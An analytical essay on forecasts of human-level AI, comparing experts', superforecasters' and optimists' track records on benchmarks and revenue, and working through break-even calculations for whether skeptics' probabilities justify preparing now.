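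### A forecast nearly overtaken before the survey closed

More recently, in April and May 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast the time horizon of AI models, a measure that METR publishes. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at an 80 percent success rate was an hour and a half.

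The median expert predicted that the longest such horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, while the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that more than seven months of the year were left. The figure had doubled in under three weeks, and was now above the public's median and about nine-tenths of the other two medians.

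One new model can make a trend look faster than it is, but the panel's longer forecast also looks cautious. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 takes about one and a quarter doublings over three to four years, or one doubling every two and a half to just over three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling every 10 to 20 months. These are medians from separate questions, and some panelists may have doubted that METR would have long enough tasks to measure the result. On this question, as on AGI, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts.

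### How the optimists did

Skeptics' errors mean little unless compared with the record of forecasters who expect human-level AI soon. Around the start of 2025, an online survey about the coming year in AI drew 421 respondents. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents as fairly junior and more bullish about the near term than almost anyone else.

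| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

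These forecasts were far more accurate than the superforecasters' in 2022, but they looked only one year ahead, and the forecasters already knew what ChatGPT and its successors could do. They were less accurate about AI's effects outside tests. The forecasters overestimated public worry about AI, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies reached about $30 billion. Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, typical growth assumptions would have led to a forecast of at most $19 billion.

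Some early dates have already slipped. In 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues compared their *AI 2027* scenario with events and estimated that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed they had described. At that pace, a development expected two years into the scenario would take between 2.2 and 2.9 years. They also counted their prediction that China would merge its main AI projects by mid-2026 as a miss. The 2016 ESPAI's date for HLMI, 2025, has passed too, but it hardly counts as a miss because the survey gave only a ten percent chance of HLMI by then.

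Being 10 to 30 percent slow over about a year is a much smaller error than giving a 2.3 percent chance to something that happens. But Kokotajlo's most dramatic predictions, which skeptics find least believable, have not yet been tested because they come late in the scenario, when AI takes over AI research.

### Bets and scorecards

Named critics have made fewer scorable forecasts. Marcus's bet with Brundage concerns what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, so neither man has won. Marcus correctly predicted that 2025 would end without AGI, as did nearly everyone else who made a forecast. His best-known miss is from March 2022, when he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. A year later, GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models on most tests. Marcus had been writing mainly about reliability and reasoning, and he still considers those problems unsolved.

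In 2018, Brooks made predictions with specific dates, which are easier to check. He expected people to agree on a "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, between 2023 and 2027, and later gave himself credit for this when LLMs took off in 2023. That is generous, since LLMs are a kind of deep learning. He also predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo has offered this in San Francisco for years, though Brooks objects that people still help the cars remotely.

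Many of his predictions have the form "not before" a given year, and each quiet year leaves them standing. This is weaker support than it seems. Suppose a rival had given a constant 3 percent yearly chance to an event that Brooks ruled out until 2050. The rival would have expected eight quiet years with probability

$$0.97^8\approx 0.78,$$

so eight such years favor Brooks by only $1/0.78$, or about 1.3 to 1. A single early success would count against him far more heavily.

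### From test scores to human-level AI

AI has so far done better on written tests than superforecasters expected in 2022 and, to some extent, than AI researchers expected in 2016. Concluding that their dates for human-level AI are also too late requires assuming that higher test scores bring human-level AI correspondingly closer.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that human-level AI is near and that it is far off. If test scores track progress toward it, she would expect scores as high as those of 2025 with a probability of 37 percent if it is near and 10 percent if it is far. If they don't track it, she would expect such scores with a probability of 20 percent either way. When she is certain that scores track progress, seeing the high scores raises her confidence that human-level AI is near from 50 to 79 percent. When she gives that premise only a 40 percent chance, the calculation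 is

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.37+0.6\times 0.20}{0.4\times 0.10+0.6\times 0.20}\approx 1.7,$$

and her confidence rises only to about 63 percent. The same evidence moves her less than half as far.

Epoch AI uses Erdil to illustrate that someone can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close AGI is. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between him and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. High scores therefore don't count against Erdil's forecast, or against Narayanan and Kapoor's, which itself predicts high scores.

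The 2025 survey offers a small test of this. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected it later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group was slightly ahead. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, written by the team behind *AI 2027*, treats the step from good benchmark forecasts to trust in the same people's arrival dates as a naive one. (It also treats HLMI as covering only cognitive tasks.)

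RE-Bench is meant to show whether AI can do AI research, but its tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and mostly come one at a time. A real research project may involve millions of lines of code and many people working in parallel, so a model can exceed the expert level on the benchmark and still be unable to run the project.

Not every skeptic can use this defense. Those in the 2022 tournament who dismissed recent advances as hype were making a claim about the pace of progress, and the test results are direct evidence against it. A forecaster who put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 1 percent mainly for such reasons should have raised it by now, though the benchmarks alone aren't enough to determine by how much.

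Revenue is harder for the other skeptics to dismiss because customers' spending doesn't depend on how well a test was designed. Erdil already uses it to measure progress. Epoch AI estimates that the combined revenue of the leading laboratories grew almost fivefold in 2025, much more than even the optimists had expected. One year of growth from a small base is compatible with the slowdown Erdil predicts. But if revenue keeps exceeding forecasts, the gap between tests and real work will be a weaker argument for skepticism.

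## What the figures concede and what they do not

Many skeptics put the chance of human-level AI within about ten years at between 1 and 15 percent. Several writers argue that this is enough reason to start preparing, whoever turns out to be right about the date. Gary Marcus made this kind of argument when he remarked on a 5 percent chance that he is wrong about LLMs. But the argument also depends on other premises, and skeptics who accept the probability often reject at least one of them.

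### From a bold claim to a cautious one

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) took thousands of words to defend his estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. The estimate was one of the beliefs behind a plan by the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to make AI risk a priority. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also put the chance at 10 percent or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1 percent or more.

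He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 at about the cost of human workers would probably qualify. AI that greatly sped up a few important sciences but did nothing else well might also qualify. Human-level AI would therefore very likely be transformative, but AI could become transformative before it reaches human level.

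Karnofsky considered Müller and Bostrom's survey the most useful one, with a median date of 2024 for a 10 percent chance of human-level AI, but he suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff. He based his figure more on long discussions with three early-career AI researchers: Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and a few colleagues listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked and discussed how researchers might supply them. The list was not clearly long, and nothing on it clearly required a decade of trial and error. The group's opinions pointed to a chance of at least 10 percent. Karnofsky granted that his three main advisers were friends and not a representative sample, and that outsiders could not easily check his reading of the conversations.

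Toner (2025) cites his post in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* as a sign of how far the debate has moved. Before ChatGPT, she writes, one side argued that extremely advanced AI might be only 10 or 20 years away and that people should start preparing. The other side saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30 years and wanted to work on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks this disagreement made sense at the time. Now many people with supposedly long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, which is roughly what the first side used to say.

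The panel data support her. If Karnofsky's 10 percent came from a constant yearly chance, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 would now be about 5 percent, because ten years have passed without it. The median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 14 percent chance by the same year of AI that meets a more demanding standard.

Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, focuses more on how to plan while the two sides still disagree than on which side has moved. He imagines a town beside a volcano that has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts consider that outcome credible too. Ord expects many government ministers to treat AI timelines the same way, picking whichever credible date suits them.

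### The break-even probability

The argument for preparing now has four premises. Human-level AI has a certain chance of arriving soon, its arrival would be costly for a society that hadn't prepared, preparation takes years, and early preparation would prevent some of the loss. Leaving time aside for a moment, preparing is worthwhile if

$$p\times s\times L>C,$$

where $p$ is the probability of arrival, $L$ is the loss if nobody has prepared, $s$ is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and $C$ is the cost of preparing.

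Suppose preparing takes 1 unit of resources and would avert a loss of 50 units, so $s\times L$ is 50. Preparing is worthwhile if $p$ is above 1/50, or 2 percent. The expected benefit is half a unit at a probability of 1 percent, which is less than the resources used, and 5 units at 10 percent, which is five times as much.

The assumed loss matters as much as the probability. A 10 percent chance is too low to justify spending 1 unit on preparation that would avert a loss of 8, but a 1 percent chance is enough if the averted loss is 200. For several of the forecasts, the table gives the smallest averted loss that would justify spending 1 unit.

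| Forecast | Chance of arrival | Smallest averted loss that justifies spending 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton, by 2036 (implied) | 37% | 2.7 |
| Median LEAP expert, by 2036 (implied) | 14% | 7 |
| Median AI researcher in 2023, HLMI within ten years | 10% | 10 |
| Median superforecaster in 2022, by 2036 (implied) | 4–7% | 14–25 |
| Median superforecaster in 2022, by 2030 | 1% | 100 |
| *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, by the end of 2032 | Perhaps under 0.01% | Over 10,000 |
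| Median AI researcher in 2023, FAOL within ten years | 0% | No loss is large enough |

Most of these forecasters' probabilities would justify preparing against a loss of 50, but the forecasters might not agree that the loss is that large. Arguments from skeptics' numbers often combine a skeptic's probability of human-level AI with a loss estimated by someone who is worried about AI. For the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the implied chance that powerful AI would lead to an existential catastrophe was about 0.13 percent. A fair version of the argument has to use skeptics' estimates of both the danger and the chance that human-level AI arrives.

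### When to start

If preparation takes five years, a program that starts in late 2026 will be ready in late 2031, and one that starts five years later will be ready in late 2036. Starting now is better only if human-level AI arrives between those dates, because neither program would be ready before that period and both would be ready after it.

On the curve that fits the LEAP experts' answers, the chance of AGI is about 6 percent by 2031 and 14 percent by 2036. The chance that it arrives between those years is just under 9 percent, so with an averted loss of 50, starting now is worth about 4.3 units. Waiting could save at most the 1 unit of cost, if the next five years showed that preparation was unnecessary. On the rising curve that fits the 2022 superforecasters' answers, the chance for the same five years is about 2.7 percent, so starting now is worth about 1.3 units. Their 1 percent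 for 2030 fails the test, but it is the wrong figure to use because a five-year program started in 2026 couldn't be ready by then.

Someone who is certain that human-level AI won't arrive before 2040 gains nothing by starting to prepare in 2026. She can wait until 2035, even if she thinks it almost certain to arrive in the 2040s and expects enormous losses. A high probability for the next few years also weakens the case for slow preparation. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so he values a book project at about 80 percent of what it would otherwise be worth. If he gave it a 4 in 5 chance, the book would keep only 20 percent of its value, and he should probably choose a faster project.

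Ord argues that planners can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't do so until transformative AI is nearly here, when only crude responses will be possible. That may be slightly overstated, since METR expects that seeing AI carry out month-long research projects would settle most of the disagreement in its pilot survey. Waiting for such signs is sensible if a response can follow within months, but it is a poor plan for anything that takes much longer to build. Ord's example is the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found when Ord met him ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners.

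### Whether early action helps

The fourth premise gets the least attention. In a sequel to his 2016 post, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky warned that a funder could easily do harm in this field while trying to do good. He believed publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage, which could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. He still thought the risk of doing harm was worth taking.

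A chance of doing harm raises the break-even probability considerably. Suppose the program in the example has only an even chance of working if human-level AI arrives, and a 1 in 5 chance of doing damage worth 5 units whether or not it arrives. The expected cost rises from 1 unit to 2, and the expected benefit falls to $p\times 25$. The program is now worth running only if $p$ is above 8 percent. The median LEAP expert's 14 percent for 2036 is still high enough, but the 2022 superforecasters' 4 to 7 percent no longer is.

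Early action can also be wasted. Ord thinks the leading companies, the technology and the people in government may all have changed by 2035, so a plan tailored to 2026 might no longer fit. This is a reason to prefer preparations useful under many conditions, such as training specialists, over those that depend on a particular company or president. Ord adds that people who warn that human-level AI will arrive early may lose credibility if it doesn't.

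### Are such probabilities fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first step of the calculation, at least for governments. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a doubter that a probability is right, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. She can also calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do for large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to estimate the damage. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or politics. That leaves personal judgment, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". These judgments also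 differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller.

A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because forecasts on ordinary questions are weak evidence of how well someone judges very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet the two would score almost identically. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

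Their conclusion is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, owes those people reasons they could be expected to accept. An unexplained number isn't such a reason, even if a skilled person supplied it.

The objection is weaker against forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because forecasters can work from benchmarks, revenue and half a century of earlier predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful for policy, but they complain that questions about AGI are either too vague to judge or too narrow to matter. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would equal humans on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant very little.

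Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that governments can't avoid estimates by refusing to use numbers, because calling a risk "negligible" is also a claim about its size, and a less precise one. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, about two weeks before it happened. Over the same weeks, newspapers and officials variously called an invasion unlikely, a "distinct possibility" and out of the question. The example is a good argument for using numbers instead of adjectives, but it is weaker evidence for trusting forecasts about the 2030s, because satellite images and troop movements gave the Metaculus forecasters new evidence every few days.

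Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, as another of Hickman's examples shows by accident. She imagines a person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but who would raise it to one in a thousand after a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid. The person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. Those answers can't all be right. The attack alone contributes

$$0.01\times 0.001=0.00001$$

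to the overall risk, which must therefore be at least one in 100,000, ten times the original figure. Nobody could have caught this if the person had spoken only of a remote risk and a somewhat greater one.

Both sides could accept a more limited use of the figures. A planner doesn't have to decide which forecaster is right if a measure passes or fails on every credible estimate. In the example with a loss of 50, the break-even point of 2 percent falls among the published figures, so whether the measure passes depends on the forecaster chosen. If a measure could avert the same loss for 0.2 units, the break-even point would be 0.4 percent, below all but the two lowest figures in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would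 probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable.

### What a respondent's ten percent means

AI Impacts' pooled 10 percent can't serve as a skeptic's concession because enthusiasts weigh so heavily in it. A planner who can't tell which of several well-informed people is right may still have good reason to use it, since averaging their probabilities is one reasonable way to form her own. Ord argues similarly that no one should be sure of seeing further than equally informed people who disagree. But this argument rests on disagreement among experts, and would be just as strong if no skeptic had conceded anything.

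Counting the people who give a figure above the break-even point is a better way to find out what skeptics have conceded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at least half of the researchers who gave a ten-year chance for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) answered 10 percent or more. With an averted loss of 50, these researchers are committed to preparing if they accept the other premises. Those who answered zero are not, and they include at least half of the people asked about full automation of labor (FAOL).

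People may also write "10 percent" when they only mean "unlikely". The same number can mean very different things to different people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts. Estimates can also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 percent under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another.

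Karnofsky anticipated a form of this objection. He had previously criticized "Pascal's Mugging", the argument that people should act on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff because they can't prove the chance is even tinier. He agreed that being unable to rule something out is no reason to give it a 10 percent probability. He said his own 10 percent was a real estimate, which he would have lowered if, for example, his advisers' list of unsolved problems had been much longer. He also gave 5 percent or less to developments that might sound about as likely to an outsider, such as meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive with ordinary meat within twenty years.

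Survey respondents who spend a few minutes on a question may not be so careful. If half of those who answered 10 percent would have said 1 percent after more thought, their average would be 5.5 percent, and the loss a measure must avert to be worth taking would rise from 10 to about 18. That would rule out a measure that was barely justified at 10 percent, but not one that would avert a loss of 50.

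The differences between definitions are harder to deal with. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say exactly when they enter it, but they can usefully plan from the bottom for being inside it. This is a good defense of vague terms in planning, but it doesn't justify combining a probability from one definition with a loss from another. Suppose a government is worried about mass unemployment. That loss depends on machines that can do whole jobs at a competitive price, so the relevant ten-year figure is closer to the zero for FAOL than to the 10 percent for HLMI. If the government is instead worried about a single laboratory using a very capable system to design weapons, price and the number of occupations don't matter much, and the HLMI figure may be too low.

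### Arrival, effects and catastrophe

A skeptic can agree that human-level AI might arrive by 2036 and still doubt that much would happen as a result. If Narayanan is right that the effects will take decades, society would have time to prepare after human-level AI arrived, so it would lose less by not having prepared beforehand.

The 2022 tournament shows how far estimates of AGI's arrival and of AI catastrophe can differ. The superforecasters' median estimates, which Hadshar reports, were about 75 percent for AGI by 2100 but 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI. They gave a 2.13 percent chance to a lesser catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The AI experts gave 3 percent for extinction and 12 percent for the lesser catastrophe.

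The superforecasters who answered the survey after the tournament gave a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 0.225 percent, which rose to 1 percent when they assumed AGI by 2070. Under the same assumption, their median for extinction by 2200 was 3 percent. They therefore thought that humanity would almost certainly survive the arrival of AGI, at least until 2200.

The superforecasters nevertheless ranked AI high among the risks that deserve more resources. Before and after the tournament, the organizers asked all participants to divide three things among several catastrophic risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on such risks. Experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave the most of the $50 billion to nuclear weapons and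 the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded in 2022, although they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

This ranking is more consistent with their low estimates than it seems, because a risk can be small and still be the largest on the list. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074 percent, and from AI at about five times that. But participants could only divide the money among catastrophic risks, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have taken any of it from hospitals or schools. They also didn't have to say how to spend AI's share.

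Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, try to answer the wider question with the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use. They leave out the value of people who might live in the far future, because counting them would seem to justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments can't ask for. Even so, they find that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. A rough personal analysis, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies their method to the tournament's forecasts. It concludes that even the superforecasters' low figures justify high spending, provided there are cost-effective ways to reduce the risks.

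A simplified calculation shows why. The superforecasters gave a 0.73 percent chance to an AI catastrophe by 2050. A tenth of the world's present population is about 800 million people, so the expected number of deaths is at least

$$0.0073\times 800\text{ million}\approx 5.8\text{ million}.$$

If a government valued each life at $1 million and did not apply economists' usual discount to later deaths, a program that removed one-hundredth of the risk would be worth about $58 billion.

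That figure depends on the accuracy of the superforecasters' estimate. If they overestimated the risk a hundredfold, which their track record probably couldn't reveal, the same program would be worth $580 million. There is some reason to think they overestimated it, because the 20 percent of superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave a median of only 0.088 percent for extinction by 2100. Hadshar warns that they may have predicted those answers well simply because superforecasters are a small group who often talk to one another. At either dollar value, the government would still need to find a program that removes one-hundredth of the risk, and none of the forecasts cover whether one exists.

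### How much a skeptic has granted

Someone who gives human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years can no longer dismiss it as science fiction, which used to be a respectable position. Karnofsky quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared working to prevent AI from turning evil to working on overpopulation on Mars, because evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Most skeptics who now publish a figure have given up that position. The researchers who answered zero have not, and Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the question by declining to give a date.

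A skeptic who gives a 10 percent chance of human-level AI within the decade still sees a 90 percent chance that it won't arrive by then. Someone can give that estimate and also think that LLMs are a dead end, as Sutton does. Even Karnofsky's 2016 argument allowed for up to three further breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning.

People who agree on the probability can also want very different policies. Toner recommends better ways to measure and understand AI systems, independent organizations to verify companies' claims, and more technical expertise in government. Others who take early arrival seriously want to halt development. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent and a measure would then avert a loss of 50 units, it is worth taking if it costs less than 5. If Toner's measures cost 1 unit and a halt costs 30, the same skeptic should support Toner's measures and oppose the halt, unless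 the halt would avert a loss of more than 300.
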